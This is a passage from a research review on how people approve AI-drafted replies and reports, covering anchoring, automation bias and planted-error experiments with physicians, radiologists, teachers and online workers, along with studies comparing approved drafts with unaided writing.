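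That is a good argument when the goal is the highest average accuracy and the AI is more accurate than the person. It is less reassuring when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because a false 14-day limit reaches the customer whether the manager deferred to the AI for good reason or was anchored by its answer.

The effect of time is also still uncertain. Collins notes that the result in the first experiment was barely significant, though the pathology experiment found an effect in the same direction. Direct tests of numerical anchoring found no benefit from extra time. The difference may be because a student's record or a tissue image gives people something to examine, whereas someone guessing a general-knowledge figure has little to check.

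### Experiments that can separate them

An experiment can answer Collins only if anchoring and sensible use of the AI's information would lead to different behaviour. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues comes closest. By the end, both groups had seen the same X-rays and the same AI output, so a difference in their final diagnoses cannot come from a difference in information. The effect of the red triangle strengthens the case for anchoring, because the triangle added almost no information to the percentage beside it. But neither result shows which group was mistaken. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who answered before seeing its output may have relied on it too little.

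The pathology weights are inconclusive because a weight of 0.44 on the AI is close to the 0.5 that advice researchers consider rational when two sources are about equally good.

Another approach is to calculate how much the advice was worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the value that an AI's advice adds to a person's judgment as:

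best average result using both − best average result using the person's judgment alone

They illustrate their framework with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, who loses 50 points for carrying it on a dry day and 100 for getting wet. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to carry the umbrella, which loses an average of 30 points a day. Following a forecast that is right 80% of the time loses only 13, so the forecast saves 17 points a day and the best policy is to follow it every day. If the forecast is no better than a coin flip, following it loses 32.5, which is worse than ignoring it. A person who follows the forecast every day has an agreement rate of 100% in both cases, but she is making a mistake only in the second.

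This benchmark can show whether people rely on an AI too much or too little if the researchers know how accurate the AI is and participants have had a fair chance to learn this. Researchers also need an outcome to score decisions against, such as whether it rained, and a reply about a late refund doesn't provide one.

### Advice from machines and advice from people

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments in the Netherlands that found no sign of automation bias, in which people follow an algorithm where they would question a person. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence and was attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people gave the same result, and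 1,345 civil servants in a third did not automatically defer to the algorithm either.

In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. So people who reject some advice are not necessarily judging it independently, since they may question a draft only when it contradicts what they already believe.

These results count against a special trust in machines, but they don't rule out anchoring, because people could rely heavily on both sources to the same degree.

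Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, report six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* in which lay people followed advice more when they believed it came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants could see evidence against the advice, which may explain part of the difference. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes excessive compliance and unwarranted distrust as opposing tendencies, and suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which will dominate. It also notes that people show less automation bias when they are socially accountable for a decision, as an approver is to some degree when her name is on the letter.

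Training might also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified a target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsidered. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI contributed, but the cadets had also chosen an army career, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

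### How approving a draft differs

Like the research on anchoring, these findings apply most directly to the amounts, dates and simple choices in a draft. If the agent proposes $40, even an experienced manager will probably offer an amount closer to $40 than they would have otherwise.

The experiments probably understate the influence of the letter as a whole. In Fogliato and colleagues' display, every finding started at "no", so a radiologist had to click to agree with a red triangle. In an approval queue, agreeing is easiest. The AIs in the pathology and student experiments were also wrong often enough for an attentive person to notice, whereas a good agent's errors may be rare.

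The radiologists also had to answer 33 questions about every X-ray, whether or not the AI had marked anything, while the manager has no such list to remind her of a bare wire that the draft leaves out. The questions may be why the timing of the AI's output made little difference to how many of the unmarked findings the radiologists reported: 7% when they saw the output at once and 8% when they answered first. One radiologist wanted to give up the questions too, and suggested that the tool would be more productive if it wrote its findings into a report for the radiologist to edit.

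## Experiments that plant errors in drafts

Among the experiments that measure catch rates with planted errors, the one most like an ordinary approval queue had doctors answer messages from patients.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

Biro and colleagues published this experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 invented patient messages, every one with an AI draft of the reply. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

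- One draft had a typo in the name of a medication.
- Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- In a third case, the patient had urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the draft did not recognise them.
- In the last, a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days, and the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses.

For each of the four faulty drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error, according to epocrates. Only five recognized the child's ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one physician corrected all four.

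For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the text unedited, but at least 13 missed the error. At least four physicians per draft must therefore have edited the text without correcting the error. A clinic that tracked only its edit rate would count these physicians as careful reviewers.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. But 19 of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. People judge a system partly by the mistakes they notice, so when they miss many errors, the drafts can look better than they are.

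All 20 physicians worked from drafts, and no comparison group wrote its own replies to the same messages, so the experiment cannot show how many of the errors the drafts caused or how far they swayed the physicians' judgment. The typo almost certainly came from the draft. But without a draft, a physician whose knowledge of vaccination was out of date might have given the same outdated advice, and a hurried one might still have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The experiment does show that approval was a weak safeguard against these four errors.

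### When checking is the whole task

People catch far more errors when they are given one claim at a time and asked whether it is right. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually chosen the figures. Each screen showed a table from a report, a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

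Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a real figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it.

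A wrong digit and a typo in a medication's name are both small errors, but the online workers caught 82% of the wrong digits and the physicians caught at most 35% of the typos. The two groups differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the workers knew their job was to find errors, and they had a single number to check with the source table beside it. The physicians had a whole message to answer, and nothing directed them to the medication's name.

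Radiologists also do well when their task is to find errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in a set of 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and less senior colleagues found 80.0%. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors in reports that contained up to seven planted ones. They raised few false alarms, recording three errors in 32 readings of reports with none. But they missed some of the planted errors, recording an average of 4.2 per reading when a report contained five to seven.

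*RadMatch* also suggests that some errors counted as missed may have been noticed but judged too minor to correct. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they caught to be insignificant. Some of Biro's physicians may likewise have seen the typo and decided that the patient would understand, but that would not excuse leaving the error in the case of a child with ketoacidosis.

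### The cost of saying no

Beck and colleagues also tested how people respond when rejecting an answer takes extra work. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type the correct one. The second group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones.

The researchers describe this as reduced engagement. Their results fit a change in threshold at least as well, with the extra work making participants want more evidence before they objected. Participants who had to type a correction were slightly better at telling right figures from wrong ones (68% accuracy against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers took people's characteristics into account.

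Whether that does harm depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In a table of emissions, a missed error and a false alarm may be about equally bad. In the lamp shop, a missed error is worse, because approving the false 14-day limit cheats a customer out of a refund, while doubting a good reply takes a few minutes of the manager's time. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge whether the AI's answers are correct and another could supply the corrections, so that people don't make extra work for themselves by objecting.

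Half of the participants could also earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could. More effort also wouldn't help someone who didn't know about the two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

The third manipulation tested first impressions by making the AI's first three figures all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. Theories of complacency predict that a good record makes people careless, but three correct figures are a much shorter record than months of good drafts.

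People also did not slow down for errors, spending an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one. An employer who monitored approval times could not have used them to tell which figures needed a second look.

### Errors that leave no trace in the text

Biro and colleagues planted both wrong statements and omissions. The typo and the vaccination advice were wrong statements, and the unrecognised clot was an omission. The ketoacidosis draft combined the two, because it left out an emergency and gave a harmless explanation instead. The experiment had 20 physicians, and the number who caught each error ranged only from five to seven, which is too little data to rank the errors by how easily physicians catch them.

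A study of mammograms gives clearer evidence, although its AI marked suspicious areas on images and did not write text. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI marked nothing on images that showed cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less closely. Marks in the wrong place harmed their performance much less. Taib and colleagues, who ran the study, found that radiologists still dismissed false marks well, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

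A radiologist can look where a false mark is and see that nothing is there, but a missing mark gives her no prompt to look. Likewise, the lamp shop manager could doubt a false sentence about the bare wire, but would have nothing to doubt if the draft didn't mention it.

Errors other than omissions can also be hard to see. Beck's participants caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule, although every figure was on the screen. As with the missed clot, the output looks fine until the reader works out the answer herself. She can catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to catch ketoacidosis she has to make the diagnosis, which the draft appeared to have done for her.

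### Good prose as a disguise

An error may also be harder to see in a well-written document. To test this, Atlassian, which sells software for teamwork, asked 903 office workers to review a colleague's proposal to reduce requests to an IT help desk by building a self-help website. The proposal had two flaws. It contained no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits instead of by the fall in requests.

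One group read a rough version, a second read a version that AI had polished, and a third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Compared with readers of the rough version, readers of the unlabeled polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan, 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure, and 18% less willing to offer criticism. They also spent 62% more time on the review, so they had not skimmed it.

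The effect almost disappeared when readers got both the label and the request. The share who thought the document was nearly finished fell from 37% to 21%, and readers became as willing to criticise as the group with the rough version. The experiment always used the label and the request together, so it can't separate their effects. Asking people directly for criticism may account for most of the change.

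Atlassian reports only relative changes in how many readers noticed the flaws. A drop of 22% could mean that the share who noticed the missing plan fell from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to 8%. The company also bases advice on the results, though no outside team has repeated the test yet.

If the effect is real, it does not depend on trust in machines, because the readers were judging a colleague's proposal. People have long been able to take rough writing as a hint of rough thinking. A language model writes equally smooth prose whether or not it has interpreted the case correctly, so readers lose that hint. An "Early Draft" label would be an awkward replacement in an approval queue, where the system presents each reply as ready to send, and a manager who saw the label on every reply would probably soon stop noticing it.

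### Whether the AI label matters

Another experiment kept the error the same and changed only who had supposedly made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark a piece of student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher that the score came from either a colleague or an AI. A list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

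They then measured how far each teacher's own score was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Suggested score | Average distance from fair score: colleague | Average distance from fair score: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh scores less if they thought the scores came from an AI. The paper's headline figure is a gap 22% larger, from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' backgrounds. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. For overly lenient scores, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

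The choice of label made less difference than one might expect, compared with the errors that remained under both labels. The teachers had the correct answers in front of them, and the arithmetic was trivial. Yet if all their scores fell between the suggested score and the fair one, they moved on average only about half of the way from the suggested 5 to a fair 8, and less than 40% of the way from 5 to a fair 2. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of giving weak students some credit for trying, at least where the suggested score was too high. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group without a suggested score.

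Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, but the evidence is unclear. On average, teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when it was harsh, yet the paper's analysis attributes most of the label's effect to the AI seeming more able. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the AI to fit the score they had just given.

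Other experiments have found no difference between the two sources. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice made people less accurate whichever label it carried. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments likewise found no special deference to algorithms. Special trust in machines may therefore add to the influence of an AI's advice when that advice is strict, as in a draft refusal for the lamp shop, but wrong advice does harm even without that trust.

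### Faulty advice for doctors with AI training

If people miss errors because they don't know how AI fails, teaching them should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got them after the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

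NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to use the recommendations. Physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with faulty advice. The two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3% on a broader score for the quality of their reasoning.

These averages understate the damage in the cases that had errors, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it must have been right in only about 62% of the faulty ones:

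(90.5% + 62%) ÷ 2 ≈ 76%

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but they compared sound advice with faulty advice and had no group that worked without advice. Suppose physicians on their own would have been right 80% of the time. Sound advice would then have raised their accuracy by about 10 points, and faulty advice would have lowered it by about 18. Only the 18 points would be harm, and the other 10 would be help that the group with faulty advice did not get. Because everyone had taken the 20 hours of training, the trial also can't show whether it helped, only that it left plenty of room for error.

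### Drafts compared with no drafts

Unlike Biro's experiment, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) compared reports written with and without a draft. Three radiologists wrote some reports by filling in a standard template and others by editing a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The radiologists averaged 573 seconds per report with the template and 435 with the drafts, and the reports written from drafts did not contain significantly more clinically important errors.

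This result is more encouraging about approval than the one for patient messages. A radiologist has to look at the scan in either condition, which may keep her from simply adopting the draft's interpretation. But the study had only three readers, so it could have missed a substantial increase in errors.

A much larger study took place in a working hospital system. *GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* reports that it included 23,960 X-rays, half of which came with an AI draft. Reports took 159.8 seconds with a draft and 189.2 without. Morton writes in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that the researchers found no decrease in clinical accuracy. They planted no errors, so the study measured the combined accuracy of the AI and the radiologists and can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

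Reviewers may also judge drafts differently as they get used to a tool. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes five radiologists who read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. During the experiment, their reading time per image fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, while the share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. These changes could reflect habituation, or the radiologists could have learned which of the AI's odd phrases were harmless. Planting a few errors at the start and end of the experiment would have shown which explanation was right.

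### Who catches more errors

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of Beck's participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI and automation more let more wrong figures through. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have been more accurate for some other reason, such as being generally more careful.

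Among the Greek teachers, those who thought more highly of the grader's ability stayed further from the fair score, which agrees with Beck's result. As a group, the teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague but still deferred to its harsh scores. Megalokonomou concludes that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. That conclusion rests on the teachers' average opinion, and a profession that distrusts AI on average can still contain many people who trust it too much.

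Younger people were more easily misled in three of the experiments. Beck's participants under 35 missed more errors than older ones. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51 and no clear effect on the rest. Atlassian found steep drops among people under 30 and entry-level staff, and hardly any among managers or people over 45. These results don't prove that experience explains the difference. Among the teachers, years in the job made no significant difference, and those with postgraduate degrees or more confidence with technology deferred more to the AI.

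Experience did help radiologists reject wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, who did best, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

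### The catch rates side by side

The table gives the share of errors that people corrected or resisted. It leaves out the teachers, whose scores shifted by varying amounts, and the Atlassian study, which published no absolute rates.

| Experiment | Task | Wrong statements or suggestions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians edit replies to patients | 25–35% | 25–35% |
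| Beck and colleagues | Online workers check single figures | 82% (wrong digits), 77% (wrong cell), 31% (broken rule) | None planted |
| Gertz and colleagues | Radiologists search reports for errors | 80–89%, both kinds together | Included at left |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists categorise mammograms | 20–46% | None planted |
| Taib and colleagues | Radiologists look for cancer with AI marks | False marks mostly dismissed | 39% |
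| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians diagnose written cases | About 62%, by the estimate above | Not separated |

People caught the largest share of errors when their only task was to find errors visible on the page. They caught a smaller share when they had to reach their own conclusion and the AI had already offered one. An approver is nearly always in the second situation. She may have a vague duty to check the draft, but her actual task is to get the patient or customer an answer.

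Errors were also common in these experiments, affecting 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch's main set, half of the cases in Qazi's faulty-advice group and four of the seven figures that Beck scored. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, as baggage-screening research suggests, they could catch a smaller share of the errors made by an agent that is usually right. On the other hand, Biro's physicians knew that no real child was at risk, and some might have read the message about the stomach bug more carefully if one had been.

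## Experiments that compare approved drafts with what people write unaided

Researchers estimate what approvers would have written without a draft, which catch rates can't show, by comparing writing done with and without one. Some have the same people write both ways, and others give the same questions to different people, only some of whom get drafts.

### Political opinions in the writer's words and in an AI's

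*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK each considered three political propositions, such as that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

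An AI model then wrote its own version of the paragraph, working from only the writer's rating, only their reasons or only their full paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, and then asked which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Laziness can't easily explain this preference, because both paragraphs were already finished and choosing either took the same effort. In just over half the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

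The researchers had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs, without mentioning AI to them. The main analysis left out every AI paragraph that a writer had liked less than their own, so it covers only text that the writers might have sent. With the AI's help, writers seemed to these readers 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme in their views. They also seemed more optimistic, less angry and better educated.

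Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how acceptable they would find such changes, on a scale where 50 is neutral.

| Change in how readers saw the text or its writer | Size of the change (points) | Acceptability to writers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | 23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | 9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | 8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme | 4.5 | 35.0 |

The writers got the improvements in quality they wanted, but most also approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, which they did not want. The researchers also found that readers' impressions matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely when the paragraphs came from the AI. This is evidence against the writers' belief that the AI had expressed their opinions better.

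A shift of 4.5 points is small for any one paragraph. But the three AI models in the study, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, nearly always changed readers' impressions in the same direction, so the shifts would not cancel out over many texts. The AI versions also made writers seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since if a few readers happened to rate a paragraph low, any second version would tend to score higher. But the overall spread of the confidence ratings also narrowed.

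The AI changed how writers came across more when it knew less about their views. The average change across 20 traits was 10.5 points when the AI had only the rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote the full paragraph. An agent that drafts replies for an approval queue usually has even less information than a rating. The lamp-shop agent, for example, reads the customer's message and the shop's terms, but nothing about the manager's view of the case.

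Every writer in this study had also put their own view into words before seeing the AI's version. Most theories of anchoring predict that this protects people from a draft's influence, but it clearly did not protect these writers fully. It may still have helped, but without a group that saw the AI paragraph first, the study can't show how much.

### Readers trusted the AI versions more

In a follow-up study, 802 readers each had 20 pence per round to keep or share with the author of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the author would receive three times the amount shared and could return some of it, so sharing more indicated more trust. Readers shared about 1.6 pence more when they read the AI version. In another study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI versions moved them 1.4 points further toward the paragraph's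 position than the writers' own words did.

Both effects were larger, at 2.5 pence and 2.9 points, for the paragraphs where the AI had most changed how the writer came across. Where the AI had changed that impression little, readers gave only 0.6 pence more and were no more persuaded. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion drives the effects. But their measure of distortion includes gains in clarity and information, so the most distorted paragraphs may often have been ones where the writer's own attempt was weak. Readers may have responded to a better argument as much as to a false impression of the writer.

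### Warnings, a prompt and a filter

Writers might have approved the more extreme paragraphs because they didn't know that AI could have this effect. To test this, Röttger and colleagues repeated the study with 669 new writers and showed most of them a warning, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Those writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or which version they preferred. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the paragraphs, nearly the same rate as in the main study.

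The researchers take this as evidence that ignorance was not the cause. It does suggest that the cause was not ignorance of AI's general tendency to exaggerate. But the warning didn't point out specific exaggerations, and a writer who knows about the tendency can still fail to notice that a particular sentence is stronger than the one she would have written.

In the next study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to fix the AI's paragraphs by adding 113 words to its instructions. The added text explained the problem and told the AI to preserve the writer's position. Writers seemed 7.4 points more extreme without the added text and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

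A filter worked better. It used two reward models, which are AI models trained to score text, in this case by predicting how extreme readers would find it. One used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The other scored several candidate paragraphs from the AI, and the system showed the writer the one closest to that prediction, with a larger penalty for candidates that were too extreme. This cut the shift from 7.4 points to 3.4.

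But the writers liked the filtered paragraphs less, preferring them to their own in 49% of cases, compared with 59% without the filter. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so selecting paragraphs that seemed less extreme also meant losing some of the confidence and clarity that writers valued. A company that trained its models on which drafts people accept could therefore end up favouring the less faithful version.

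The participants in these studies faced no consequences from the text. A writer who planned to post the paragraph under her own name might have read it more carefully. Tone also matters a great deal in writing about political opinions, and the same change would hardly be noticeable in a delivery notice.

### Nine eye surgeons and 144 questions

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists at an eye hospital in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, taken from a chatbot for patients. Three different doctors answered each question. One wrote from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and the third told the AI how to revise its draft.

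The doctors who could edit directly changed 34 of the 144 drafts, or 24%. Some of their corrections were important. When a patient asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation, the draft said no, and one doctor changed the answer to say that some steps do use needles. Another draft said to fast for six hours before surgery, which is suitable for a general anaesthetic. Cataract patients usually have a local one, and a doctor noted that they need to fast for only two hours.

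One doctor described a draft he chose not to correct. It said patients could wash their hair in the bath after one week, but he would have said two. He left it because it was "not completely wrong", and said he edited only where he strongly disagreed.

His decision is a real example of the lamp shop's problem with late refunds. Both one week and two weeks may be medically defensible, so an experiment with planted errors would not count the draft as bad. But the patient got the AI's advice on the authority of a doctor who would have said something else. The effort of editing can hardly explain why he approved the draft, since he only had to change one number. He seems to have held it to a lower standard than his own answer, asking whether it was acceptable rather than whether it was what he would tell a patient.

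Another doctor at the hospital saw an advantage in this. He said that if patients ask when to come back after surgery, some surgeons may say the next day and others the next week, while the hospital would want them all to give the same answer. Drafts can help with that, but the hospital should set the standard. In this study, the standard came from a language model whose instructions the researchers had not adapted to practice in India.

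### How long an approval took

The doctors spent an average of 27.9 seconds per answer when they worked from an editable draft, and 50.2 seconds on the drafts they changed. Sharma and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the 110 drafts that doctors left alone, but it follows from the other two:

(144 × 27.9 − 34 × 50.2) ÷ 110 ≈ 21 seconds

The drafts were about 350 characters long, or roughly 60 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a doctor could read one in 15 seconds. That leaves about 6 of the 21 seconds to read the patient's question and decide whether the draft answered it. An experienced surgeon who has heard the question hundreds of times may need no longer, so a 21-second approval isn't necessarily careless. A doctor has enough time to notice a statement that looks wrong, but hardly enough to compose an answer first and compare the draft with it. The times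 also varied widely, so many approvals were probably much quicker than the average.

Doctors who wrote from scratch took 52 seconds, almost the same as those who edited a draft, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts that nobody changed. The questions that led to edits may have been harder, which would make editing look slower than it is. Even so, a doctor who corrected every small departure from her own practice would have saved little or no time with the drafts. An employer who introduces drafts to save time is relying on people to send most of them unchanged.

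### Whether the drafted answers were better

The surgeons later rated one another's answers without being told how each was written. They judged the answers that began as drafts to be more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. They rarely rated an answer harmful, but did so 14 times for answers written from scratch, compared with 7 for edited drafts and 5 for drafts revised by instruction.

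This is good evidence that the drafts improved the answers on average, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters and edited drafts averaged 335, so the raters could often have guessed which was which, and longer answers have an obvious advantage on completeness. Second, no patients rated the answers. The doctors said that patients prefer short answers, and most of the doctors' direct edits made the drafts shorter.

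A different doctor answered each question in each condition, so the study also can't show what any particular doctor would have written without the draft. The exception is the doctor who left the one-week advice in, who said what he would have written.

### Cancer doctors who wrote first and edited later

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists first replied to invented patient messages as they would in their clinics. They then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages in both stages.

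The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Length alone is weak evidence of how independently the doctors judged the drafts, since a busy doctor may agree with every sentence of a long draft she wouldn't have had time to type. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The mix of content in the edited drafts differed clearly from that in the doctors' own replies, but not detectably from that in the unedited drafts.

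Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts contained more education and more advice on self-care and what to do if things got worse. But they were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. The edited replies could contain more education because the drafts saved doctors the typing, but that can't explain why a doctor who would normally tell a patient to come in would leave out an instruction that takes only a few words to add. The published comparison covers the overall mix of content, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

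Such omissions can be dangerous. The doctors judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and a risk of death in one. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* attributes the errors mostly to misjudging how urgent a case was, and seldom to wrong medical facts. An approver who checks each sentence for accuracy could miss such an error, as most physicians did when a planted draft treated a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach virus.

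The doctors also agreed with one another more when they had drafts. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. It rose from 0.10 for the unaided replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. The drafts may have helped doctors find the right answer, but two people who lightly edit the same text will also end up with similar replies, whether or not the text is right. The researchers could have given two doctors different drafts for the same message to see whether the doctors still agreed.

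Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may have adopted the AI's assessment of a case instead of using the AI to phrase their own. That is plausible, but 58% of the drafts were acceptable without any editing, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. Doctors in real clinics may also change more of the substance. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one study of a live system in which examples showed that physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits.

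Clinicians can tell better drafts from worse ones. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without being told which system had written each reply. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 2.95 to drafts from the records system Epic, and 4.27 and 4.39 to drafts from two newer systems that a hospital ran itself. They also thought the better drafts would take less work to edit. Clinicians who edit a good draft only lightly may therefore be judging its quality correctly, although Cao and colleagues did not measure how much they would have changed in the drafts.

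### People keep less when they are paid to be different

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two experiments on whether the reward for the finished text affects how much of an AI draft people keep. In the larger one, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, half of them with an AI assistant. The researchers paid some participants bonuses for originality and the rest bonuses for meeting a standard of quality.

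The researchers then checked which three-word sequences in each pitch had come from the AI, leaving out any that the writer had typed into a request first. The median share from the AI was 87% among people rewarded for quality and 67% among those rewarded for originality. The second group's pitches also differed more from one another. In the smaller experiment, 200 people wrote short stories. The differences were in the same direction, but the difference in variety could have been due to chance.

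People can therefore depart from an AI's text when they have a reason to. But anchoring also weakens when people have incentives to resist it, so the result doesn't show why they keep so much text otherwise. People rewarded for quality may have kept more because the AI wrote well. Pitches and stories written with its help scored higher for technical quality, though another AI model gave most of those scores. Even people paid to be original typically took two thirds of their pitch from the AI.

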